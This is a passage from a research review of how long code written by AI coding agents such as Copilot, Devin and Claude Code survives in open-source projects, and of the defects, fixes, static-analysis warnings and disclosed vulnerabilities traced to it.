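- agent retention = human retention raised to the power of the hazard ratio

For example, if 70% of people's lines remain after six months, a hazard ratio of 0.83 implies that 74% of agents' lines remain, and a ratio of 1.5 implies that 59% do.

Some projects rewrite their code much more often than others. If agents work mostly in those projects, their lines will look short-lived regardless of quality. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying the model by repository, so that it compares agent-written lines only with human-written lines in the same project.

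### Is agents' code disposable?

GitClear's figures led Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, to test what they call the "disposable code hypothesis", which is that projects merge agents' code quickly but soon have to change or delete it. (They are a different team from Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, who compared merge rates.)

The researchers followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories of the AIDev dataset. The last pull requests merged at the end of July 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of that year, so every line had at least five months to change. They left out third-party code and build output, because projects replace such files in bulk. About a third of the human-written lines were in these files. If they had been included, the share of human-written lines counted as changed would have been 50% instead of 30%.

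The hazard ratio for changes to agents' lines, relative to people's, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when each pull request counted equally. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of people's. But when each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is not significantly different from 1.

Rahman and colleagues use an invented repository with 100 human pull requests to explain why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, and somebody reformats them all a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each that never change. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally (10,000 of 10,990 lines) and 1% if every pull request counts equally.

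Both figures are correct. A company needs the first to know how much of its new code people will change, but the second is more useful for deciding how far to trust the next pull request.

The advantage of agents' code appeared only after the first two weeks. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in that period, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so a company that measured only two-week churn would have missed the advantage.

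The advantage also didn't extend to every agent. The researchers separated Devin, which developers give whole tasks, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. They call the other four supervised assistants because a developer starts each task and reviews the result. The supervised assistants had a hazard ratio of 0.76, while Devin's was 0.95, which was not significantly different from 1.

Some of the supervised assistants' advantage may come from which files they changed and when their code merged. About 36% of their lines were in test files, compared with 24% of people's, and lines in test files tend to last longer. Adjusting for each file's type and history removed about a quarter of the advantage for agents as a whole. The supervised assistants' pull requests also merged about two months later than the human ones, at the median. When the researchers compared only code from the same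 repository and the same month, the ratio was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). This estimate is imprecise because few months had both kinds of code in one repository, but timing could explain part of the advantage.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict, at merge time, which of the files agents had worked on would change later. A simple model that used only a file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months predicted this better than models that took the code as input. Retention may therefore reflect how much editing a file usually gets at least as much as the quality of its code.

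These results are strong evidence against the disposable code hypothesis, at least for mid-2025 agents in established open-source projects. Agents' code as a whole did not change significantly sooner than people's in any of the designs. The evidence that agents' code lasts longer is weaker, because it depends on the weighting.

### Similar lifespans but more bug fixes

Two groups of lines can last equally long but change for different reasons. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, therefore looked separately at corrective maintenance, meaning later changes that fix faults rather than add features or tidy the code. They followed the lines added to 182 active open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, so their data include more recent agents.

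Overall, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) compared with people's, which is not a significant difference. At the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of people's, but agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. Survival analysis corrects for this difference in age.

For corrective maintenance alone, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The relative difference is large, but the absolute difference is 13 lines per 1,000, and some of those may have been correct lines that a developer had to adjust while fixing a fault elsewhere. Agents' lines were less likely than people's to change for some other reasons, such as formatting or preparing a release, which helps explain why agents' and people's lines had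 similar lifespans overall.

Xia and Miller also tested whether fixes accumulate as a project takes in more agent-written code. Using a dataset with one entry per repository per month, they related the share of a repository's code that agents had written by the end of one month to the share of its commits that were corrective in the next.

When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. For commits by people, the odds were 8.6% higher. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If 20% of commits would otherwise be corrective, an 8% increase in the odds raises that share to about 21.3%.

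Agents may not be the cause of this association. Xia and Miller controlled for the number of commits and each repository's usual rate of fixes, but they don't list a control for the calendar month. Agents' share of the code generally grew during the year, so anything else that increased bug fixing over the same period could produce the same pattern.

The difference between agents' and people's lines varied widely from project to project. It was larger in projects that merged a greater share of their pull requests without review. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the hazard ratio was on average about 6% higher. This fits the idea that reviewers catch problems that would otherwise need fixing after the merge. But the six project characteristics in the model together accounted for only 6% of the variation. Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing is also associated with a larger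 difference, yet they estimated a higher ratio in projects that changed test files more often, although this result isn't significant.

### Four studies with cruder measures

Following every line through a project's history takes a lot of computing, and other researchers have used quicker methods. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, 2026) checked whether the lines in a pull request's first commit were still unchanged up to three weeks later. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, 2026) counted later commits to files that an agent or a person had created. Kraishan (*Not All Agents Are Equal*, 2026) counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose results Rahman and colleagues summarize, looked for later pull requests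 that fixed a fault in the same file.

| Study | Unit | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | First commit of each pull request | 3 days, 1 week and 3 weeks | Human commits kept all their added lines more often than every agent's, by a small margin |
| Sawada and colleagues | File (508 by agents, 508 by people) | 6 months | Agents' files changed less often, and 11.7% of the commits to them were fixes, compared with 16.8% for people's files |
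| Kraishan | Pull request (26,283 merged) | 90 days | No agent's work needed more later commits per changed line than people's |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull request (in 218 repositories) | 30 days | A fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's |

Popescu's result is the least favorable to agents on retention. However, most of the agents' pull requests in that data went to repositories with very few stars, and most of the human ones didn't. Small, new projects may change quickly whoever writes the code, and the comparison doesn't appear to have matched agent-written lines with human-written lines from the same repository.

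Sawada's result is the most favorable to agents. Agents' files received 181 fixes in total, while the same number of human files received 284. But Sawada and colleagues warn that having few changes doesn't prove that code is good, for the same reasons that low churn doesn't. They also had to leave out Codex because they couldn't tell its commits apart from people's.

Kraishan's scores divide the number of later commits by the size of the pull request, which lowers the scores of large pull requests. If a 50-line pull request and a 500-line one each lead to five later commits, the larger one gets a tenth of the smaller one's score. Claude Code had the lowest score of any agent, but its pull requests were by far the largest, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people's. Without the division by size, Claude Code's files had only slightly fewer later commits than people's.

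Kraishan also counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents' rates didn't differ significantly from the rate for people. At least 13,000 of the roughly 23,000 agent pull requests came from repositories for which Kraishan had no human pull requests, so differences between projects could explain some of the differences in rates. Kraishan identified reverts by their commit messages, and some of these reverts may have undone a different change to the same file.

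Takerngsaksiri, like Xia and Miller, found more fixes to agents' code. The difference is again large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, because about 4% of agents' pull requests had such a fix within a month.

### Nine choices and 88 versions of the analysis

These studies used different data, but they also measured differently. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab went back to the lines from their first study to find out how much the method matters. They varied nine choices:

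- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to leave out
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a change
- how to decide whether a change was a fix
- whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one
- how to calculate the margin of error
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who made a change

They then combined the choices that affect survival into 88 specifications, or complete versions of the analysis. Devin and the supervised assistants each had 44, of which 22 compared code across repositories and 22 within them.

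A program that tracks a line by its number will wrongly report a change when somebody inserts another line above it. The researchers checked 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes this method reported were real. A method that follows the line itself, even when it moves to another place or file, was right 99% of the time.

How a change is defined can also make a project's rework look greater than it is. Nearly a fifth of the edits to existing lines altered only the spacing. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check, and 111 of those edits did not change the code's structure.

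One very large pull request skewed Devin's results, which is the problem Rahman and colleagues illustrated with their 10,000-line example. The pull request, to a project called pdfme, contained 36,537 lines, or 42% of all the Devin lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of its lines changed. When each line counted equally, Devin's hazard ratio across repositories was 0.90, so its code appeared to last slightly longer than people's. The ratio was 1.19 when each pull request counted equally and 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines did. By the last measure, the same code appeared to change much sooner than people's.

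### Why Devin's verdict fell from 15 to 3

The choice that mattered most for Devin was how to calculate the margin of error. The simplest calculation treats every line as independent, so a commit that reformats 5,000 lines counts as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence, even though it was a single decision by one project. Researchers can correct for this by clustering the errors, which accounts for the tendency of lines from the same pull request or repository to change together.

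The table shows how many of Devin's 22 specifications across repositories gave each verdict under three ways of calculating the errors.

| How the errors were calculated | Devin's code lasts longer | No significant difference | Devin's code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

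Clustering by repository is the most convincing of these, because one project's habits affect all of its pull requests. Clustering widened the confidence interval for the basic comparison, in which each line counts equally, from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. The wider interval is consistent with Devin's lines lasting either much longer or much shorter, so it doesn't support the conclusion that they last longer, as the narrower one seemed to.

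The researchers also checked whether Devin's three "changes sooner" verdicts could be due to chance. They repeated the analysis 500 times, each time shuffling the labels that showed who had written each pull request. About a third of the shuffled datasets produced at least three such verdicts, so Devin's three are no reason to think its code is less durable.

None of the 22 specifications showed a significant difference between Devin's code and people's code within repositories, but only 31 repositories had both, which is too few for a precise estimate. When each line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 1.06 (interval 0.41 to 2.08). The study could have reliably detected only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13.

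About 75% of the lines written by people were unchanged at the end of the study. If the hazard ratio stayed constant, the interval means that Devin's retention in the same projects could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%. A company would probably consider 55% a serious problem and 89% an excellent result, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that Devin's lines last as long as people's.

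### What holds for Copilot

The evidence for Copilot is much firmer. Within the same 53 repositories, its lines were about a third less likely than people's lines to change at any given moment (hazard ratio 0.65, range 0.46 to 0.95).

Copilot also accounts for most of the supervised assistants' advantage. With errors clustered by repository, the supervised assistants' code lasted longer in 24 of their 44 specifications, showed no significant difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. That last specification tracked lines by number, the method that was wrong about most of the changes it reported. Codex had also done well in the first study, with a ratio of 0.69 when each pull request counted equally. In the reanalysis, which counted each line equally, its ratio was 0.83 and no longer significant.

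Copilot's lines may have lasted because they were good, or because developers gave it safer tasks or checked its work more carefully before merging it. The results are for Copilot as it was in mid-2025, and the current version may do better or worse.

The reanalysis also helps explain Popescu's less favorable result. Across all repositories, 91.7% of people's lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 81.8% of Claude Code's, 88.6% of Devin's, 93.2% of Codex's and 96.1% of Copilot's. So Claude Code and Devin did worse than people, as Popescu and colleagues had found. But when the researchers compared lines only within the same repositories, the only significant difference from people was that Copilot's lines lasted longer.

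Results vary widely between projects, so a company that looks at just one of its own could get a result that doesn't hold for the others. In the repository wandb/weave, 17% of the supervised assistants' lines changed, compared with 93% of people's. In lyqht/mini-qr, the figures were 73% and 1%, although the assistants had written just 30 lines there.

### When labels of fixes disagree

To find out why lines change, researchers have to sort thousands of commits into fixes and other work. The traditional method, searching commit messages for keywords such as "fix" or "bug", can misclassify commits. The commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines fixed no bugs, but its message began with "fix:", so the keyword rules counted it as a bug fix. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues also found that a search for "auth", meant to find security work, matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents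 add to their commits.

For the reanalysis, the researchers tested keyword rules and three language models on 618 commits that a person had labeled. They measured agreement with the person's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38, and the individual models scored 0.69 to 0.71. Agreement between two people labeling the same commits was 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person would.

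According to the keyword rules, people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code, and less often to fix faults. The language models' classifications showed no such difference. After correction for the models' known errors, fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether Devin, a supervised assistant or a person had written it.

The choice of labels also affects Xia and Miller's most important result. When the researchers applied a similar method to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective maintenance was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither was statistically significant. (The 1.37 can be above 1 even though fixes made up the same share of commits in each group, because it counts lines, and a few large fixes can change many lines.)

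This doesn't refute Xia and Miller's finding. The more reliable labels gave a ratio close to their 1.49, and their labels came from more careful rules, with a language model deciding the unclear cases. Those labels agreed closely with one researcher's check of 100 commits (kappa 0.94). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who counted only verified fixes, also found more of them after agents' pull requests. On balance, agents' code probably needed somewhat more fixing, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

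### Who makes the later changes

Code that lasts takes less work to maintain, but it also matters who does that work. People made 83% of the later commits to agents' files in Sawada's data and 88% of the commits that changed agents' lines in the reanalysis. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes to its own pull requests, but this result isn't directly comparable because they counted only verified fixes within 30 days. The other two studies counted every kind of change over at least five months.

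Agents may also be taking over more of the work of changing agent-written code. Of the agent-written lines that changed in Xia and Miller's more recent data, agents' commits changed nearly half. The researchers counted any commit that named an agent as co-author, so some of these commits came from developers using an agent.

Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot's. The researchers read 20 of Devin's changes and found that 14 continued the same feature or fix or moved on to the next in a series of similar tasks. In the first study, 12.0% of Devin's lines changed within two weeks, compared with 9.6% of people's. Some of that churn may therefore come from Devin delivering its work in stages rather than repairing faults.

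### What a long life says about correctness

A line that lasts six months in a busy part of a program has passed a practical test, because users have run it and developers have worked around it without needing to change it. If agents' code had been full of obvious faults, people would have had to replace much of it within weeks, and the studies did not find this. In Xia and Miller's study, which found the clearest excess of fixes, bug fixes changed only 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days.

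Lasting a long time is much weaker evidence of quality for code that nobody runs or reads. Rahman and colleagues looked for hidden defects by comparing the share of changes that were fixes, which was only slightly higher for agents' code (35.6%) than for people's code (32.5%). But this check can find only faults that were discovered before the end of 2025.

The number of fixes, like retention, depends both on how many faults there are and on how many of them people find. Xia and Miller's figures of 4.0% for agents and 2.7% for people could therefore fit very different fault rates. For simplicity, assume that every line changed by a bug fix was faulty. If developers found half of the faults in both groups within 180 days, 8.0% of agents' lines and 5.4% of people's were faulty. If they found only 30% of the faults in agents' code, because they understood it less well, 13.3% of agents' lines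 were faulty. If they found 75%, because they watched agents' code more closely, 5.3% were, almost the same as the 5.4% for people. Survival data alone can't show which of these is right.

Agent-written code that stays in place can still make later work harder. Pan and Zhang (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks reconstructed from 50 Python projects. The agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. When they built on their own changes, their success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower on average. Some of the gap may come from mistakes in the earlier tasks.

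## Defects found in code that was accepted and kept

Survival studies detect a fault only after someone changes the faulty line. To find faults earlier, researchers scan the code. They also count failures after release and trace disclosed vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them.

### Scanning 300,000 AI-authored commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected commits from public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Each commit carried an explicit trace of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, such as a co-author line. The researchers used static analysis, in which a program looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it:

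1. They scanned each changed file as it was before the commit and again as it was afterwards.
2. They matched the warnings in the two versions, allowing for lines that had moved.
3. They blamed the commit for a new warning only if it was on a line the commit had changed.
4. They looked for the same warning, with similar code around it, in the repository's latest version.

An "issue" here is any flagged pattern. About 89% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables. Another 5.8% were likely runtime bugs, which can make a program fail while it runs, and 5.1% were security issues.

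The best-known result is that more than 15% of commits from each assistant introduce an issue. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* repeats this figure, which comes from the first version of the source paper. The revised version gives lower figures.

| Measure | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 304,362 | about 302,600 |
| Commits that introduced an issue, by assistant | 17.3–28.7% | 7.5–14.8% |
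| Commits that introduced an issue, overall | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Tracked issues still in the latest version | 24.2% | 22.7% |

The first version's figures are inconsistent, because the overall rate can't be 8.7% if every assistant's rate is above 15%. The two calculations must have used different denominators. The revised figures are consistent, so 9.1% is the figure to quote.

About one in ten commits introduced at least one issue that the scanners flagged, but serious issues were much rarer. In the first version, 0.5% of commits introduced a likely runtime bug and 1.4% a security issue.

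The 484,606 issues were concentrated in 26,564 commits, an average of 18 each, so the problem was less widespread than the total suggests. One mistake can set off many warnings. If an agent uses a variable in 20 places without defining it, a scanner may report 20 warnings.

The same commits also fixed 449,984 existing code smells, 18,134 more than they introduced, but they introduced nearly twice as many security issues as they fixed.

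### Which issues stayed

Security issues remained most often (41.1%), followed by runtime bugs (30.3%) and code smells (22.7%). Developers can often fix code smells with automatic tools, but fixing a security weakness may require deciding how the program should work. Some developers may also have checked a security warning and correctly ignored it.

The share of issues that remained could understate how many persist, because an issue counts as resolved even if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file for another reason. Liu and colleagues also searched every branch of each repository for AI-authored commits. If some of that code never reached the main branch, its issues would appear fixed even though the project had never adopted the code.

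The individual cases give an idea of how long repairs take:

| Project | Assistant | Issue | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchiveBox | Claude Code | A catch block hid failures to load data | Hours |
| Stirling-PDF | Claude | Unused variable | One day |
| librealsense | Copilot | A constant that the commit never defined, causing a runtime error | Over three weeks |
| Firecrawl | Devin | A call that used a nonexistent variable | 42 days |
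| Data Formulator | Copilot | A table name from the user went straight into a database query | Several weeks |
| A web search tool | Devin | A web request with no time limit | Still there after more than a year |

Only the first two repairs would count towards two-week churn, which would miss the small corrections needed for the two crashes. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show what is typical.

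Devin may not have caused the problem in the last case. The cited commit's message is "style: apply final formatting changes", so Devin may only have reformatted a request that was already in the file.

### What static analysis misses and wrongly flags

Liu and colleagues report that 85.9% of flagged issues were real, so about one warning in seven was false. Even a correct warning can point to harmless code. One of the most common security rules flags Python's ordinary random number generator, which is unsafe for creating passwords but fine for shuffling a playlist. Another flags a program just for importing the standard module that runs other programs.

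Scanners also miss faults in code that looks normal. The invoice code in the first example of this report would pass, because rounding is a legitimate operation and the scanner has no rules for foreign currencies. A scanner also wouldn't detect that a user asked for five input checks and got four. The number of warnings could therefore be higher or lower than the number of defects.

### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

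In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) estimated how many warnings projects would have had without agents, which a count of warnings in agents' commits doesn't show. They studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had no such file but had the same main language and similar recent activity.

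The study used staggered difference-in-differences, the method Chen and Stratton applied to firms, with monthly data up to August 2025. It used the program SonarQube to count warnings and score complexity, which rises as code becomes harder to follow.

| Outcome | Average effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%, not statistically significant |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
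| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not statistically significant |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

The extra warnings seem to come mainly from the extra code. In a second model that accounted for changes in project size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher in that model, which is better evidence that the code itself was different.

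More complex code can slow later work even when it isn't faulty. He et al. found that projects added fewer lines after warnings or complexity had risen. But the measured increases were too small to cancel the gain from Cursor, so the researchers suspect that some developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

A configuration file shows only that someone set Cursor up, and developers in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. The study also covers agents from roughly their first year of commercial use, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Its most useful result is probably that a company can accumulate faults faster even if the number per line stays the same.

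### Failures after release

Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) team surveys technology professionals about their teams' work. One of its measures is software delivery instability, which Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* explains as how often teams have to roll back or patch code after release. Unlike a static analysis warning, a rollback means someone noticed a problem in practice.

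DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput, the amount of software that teams deliver. DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but that it "still increases delivery instability".

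Another passage, which RedMonk (2025) quotes, more cautiously describes AI adoption as "currently associated with increasing instability". A survey can support this wording better, because teams that use a lot of AI may also release more often or take more risks. People who used more AI also reported higher code quality. They may be overrating the code, or it may be good on average but arriving faster than their teams can test it. Google Cloud (2025) favors the second explanation, that a larger volume of changes causes instability where automated testing and other controls are weak.

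The figures attributed to DORA's 2026 report on return on investment need more caution. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, states that incidents per pull request are up 242% and monthly incidents nearly 60%. They can't both be true of the same teams unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half (1.60 ÷ 3.42 = 0.47), but the post describes teams as completing more work. The two figures probably come from different samples.

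The post also cites a rise in the change failure rate, the share of released changes that need repair, from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. This rise is modest, but the number of failures grows faster if a team also releases more often. If a team goes from 100 releases a month to 125, its monthly failures rise from 5 to 7.5, an increase of 50%.

Some newer evidence is encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarizes data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing and delivery services. In more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026, the success rate on projects' main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Teams may be learning to control the extra volume of code. But these runs fail only when a project's build or tests detect a problem, so they provide little information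 about latent defects.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. When someone discloses one, a public database usually publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number that identifies it. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* describes a tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, that searches these advisories and traces the faulty code to the commit that introduced it. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, the tracker records a case.

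Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by March 20, 2026, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Fourteen were critical and 25 were high risk. Four days later, the radar listed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

The 78 cases are 0.17% of the advisories, but that isn't the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix, which would leave about 11,200 to trace, and the 78 cases are 0.7% of those. Many AI-written commits also have no signature identifying them as AI-written. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register that the count is a lower bound. The AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm only about 20 of its cases.

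In one of those cases, OpenClaw had a list of the IDs of people allowed to send it messages, but it also accepted senders whose display name matched an ID on the list. Users can choose their own display names, so an attacker could send it messages by changing theirs to a permitted ID. A pattern-matching scanner would probably miss this fault, because comparing a name with a list is ordinary code.

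The tracker also attributes to Devin a vulnerability in pdfme that lets a small compressed file expand until the program runs out of memory. pdfme is the project where Devin's very large pull request had lasted so well. It is unclear whether the fault was in that pull request, but a project can evidently keep nearly all of an agent's code and still have to disclose a vulnerability that the agent introduced.

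Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the number of cases rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The number could have risen without any decline in quality, because developers were also committing much more AI-written code. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how much AI-written code was in use and how closely people were examining it.

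Tracing can also attribute a bug to the wrong commit. *Between the Commits* (2026) explains that SZZ, a well-known method, looks up who last changed the lines that a bug fix altered. If an agent had only reformatted those lines, SZZ would attribute someone else's mistake to the agent. Advisories can be unreliable too. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that JFrog found 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one repository to be AI fabrications, yet the entries reached the US government's official database. A tracker that requires a real fix in real code should avoid most such fabrications.

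Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, trained a detector to find AI-written code without signatures and applied it to more than 7,000 code changes linked to disclosed vulnerabilities. Defects introduced by AI lasted longer where review was shallow, which fits Xia and Miller's finding about projects that merge without review.

The detector may be less accurate in practice than it was in its tests. All the human-written code in its test data dates from 2008 to 2010, while the AI-written code came from recent models. The detector could therefore be separating the two partly by recognizing old and new programming styles, in which case it might mislabel code that people write today.

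### How many faults a two-week window can catch

Vulnerabilities and runtime bugs can take weeks or months to surface, so a short window misses many of them. To estimate how many, suppose that people notice the remaining faults at a constant rate and that the average delay is D days. Then

- share of faults noticed within t days = 1 − e^(−t ÷ D)

where e is about 2.718. With an average delay of 180 days, a 14-day window would catch 1 − e^(−14 ÷ 180), or about 7.5% of the faults, and a full year would catch about 87%. The 180 days is an assumption, so the table also gives results for a shorter and a longer delay.

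| Assumed average delay | Noticed within 14 days | Within 180 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | Over 99% | Nearly all |
| 180 days | 7.5% | 63% | 87% |
| 365 days | 3.8% | 39% | 63% |

These are upper limits on what churn can reflect, because a fault adds to churn only if someone also repairs it within the window by changing the faulty lines.

The little evidence on real delays doesn't fit a constant rate. In the first version of the study by Liu and colleagues, 24.8% of the issues introduced in the last three months were still there, compared with 19.2% of those more than nine months old. With a constant rate and an average delay of 180 days, about 78% of issues should remain after 45 days and 22% after 270. Most issues seem to disappear early, while the rest stay for a long time. However, the age groups contain different commits, and most of the issues are code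 smells, which can disappear without anyone noticing a defect.

A mixture of easy and hard faults would produce this pattern. Suppose half of all faults are easy, with an average delay of 7 days, and half are hard, with an average delay of 353 days, so that the overall average is still 180. A two-week window would then catch about 45% of all faults, well above 7.5%, but it would catch 86% of the easy ones and only 4% of the hard ones. A company could see many early repairs and conclude that its developers were finding the problems, even though nearly all the hard faults remained.

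Fast growth makes this worse, because most of the code is then too young for anyone to have found its faults. If the number of new faults has been doubling every T days for a long time, and people notice them at a constant rate,

- share of all faults so far that someone has noticed = T ÷ (T + 0.69 × D)

When D, the average time people take to notice a fault, is 180 days, they would have noticed 59% of all faults introduced so far if that total doubles every 180 days. They would have noticed only 42% if it doubles every 90 days, because half of the faults would be less than 90 days old.

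Growth on this scale is realistic. Liu and colleagues counted a few hundred unresolved issues from AI-authored commits in early 2025 and more than 110,000 by February 2026. Most of the increase came from growth in the number of commits. A company in this position can expect repairs to continue for some time after its agents' output levels off. The number of repairs per new line would then rise even if the agents were writing better code than before.

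### People's code has latent defects too

These findings count against agents only if people's code does better under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues had no human baseline, so their figures for agents' commits (9.1% and 22.7%) can't show that agents are worse than people. They decided against a baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human group would contain AI-written code.

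*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 AI-attributed files, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. The same problem applies here, because that rate could be higher or lower than the rate in files people write for similar purposes.

Liu and colleagues cite research from before coding agents, which found that developers introduced code smells during normal work and that the smells often stayed for long periods. Agents may copy some of their faults from human code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents repeat insecure patterns that they find in a project. Agents can also help with repairs, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for signs that agents contributed to the commits that fixed disclosed vulnerabilities.

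The studies that make a comparison suggest a less serious problem than the raw counts do. Projects that adopted Cursor gained no more warnings than expected from their growth, though their code was more complex. Xia and Miller found more bug fixes to agents' lines than to people's, and SWE-chat found far more security warnings in vibe-coded commits but hardly more in collaborative ones. Agents' code may therefore have somewhat more latent defects than people's, by an amount that depends heavily on how closely developers check it.

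A better comparison would scan agents' and people's commits from the same projects and months, separate file types, and follow both groups for at least a year. Session logs like SWE-chat's could solve the labeling problem that deterred Liu and colleagues, because they record who wrote each line. The researchers would also need to examine both groups equally closely, because if security teams search agents' code harder, they will find more faults in it even if the two are equally good.
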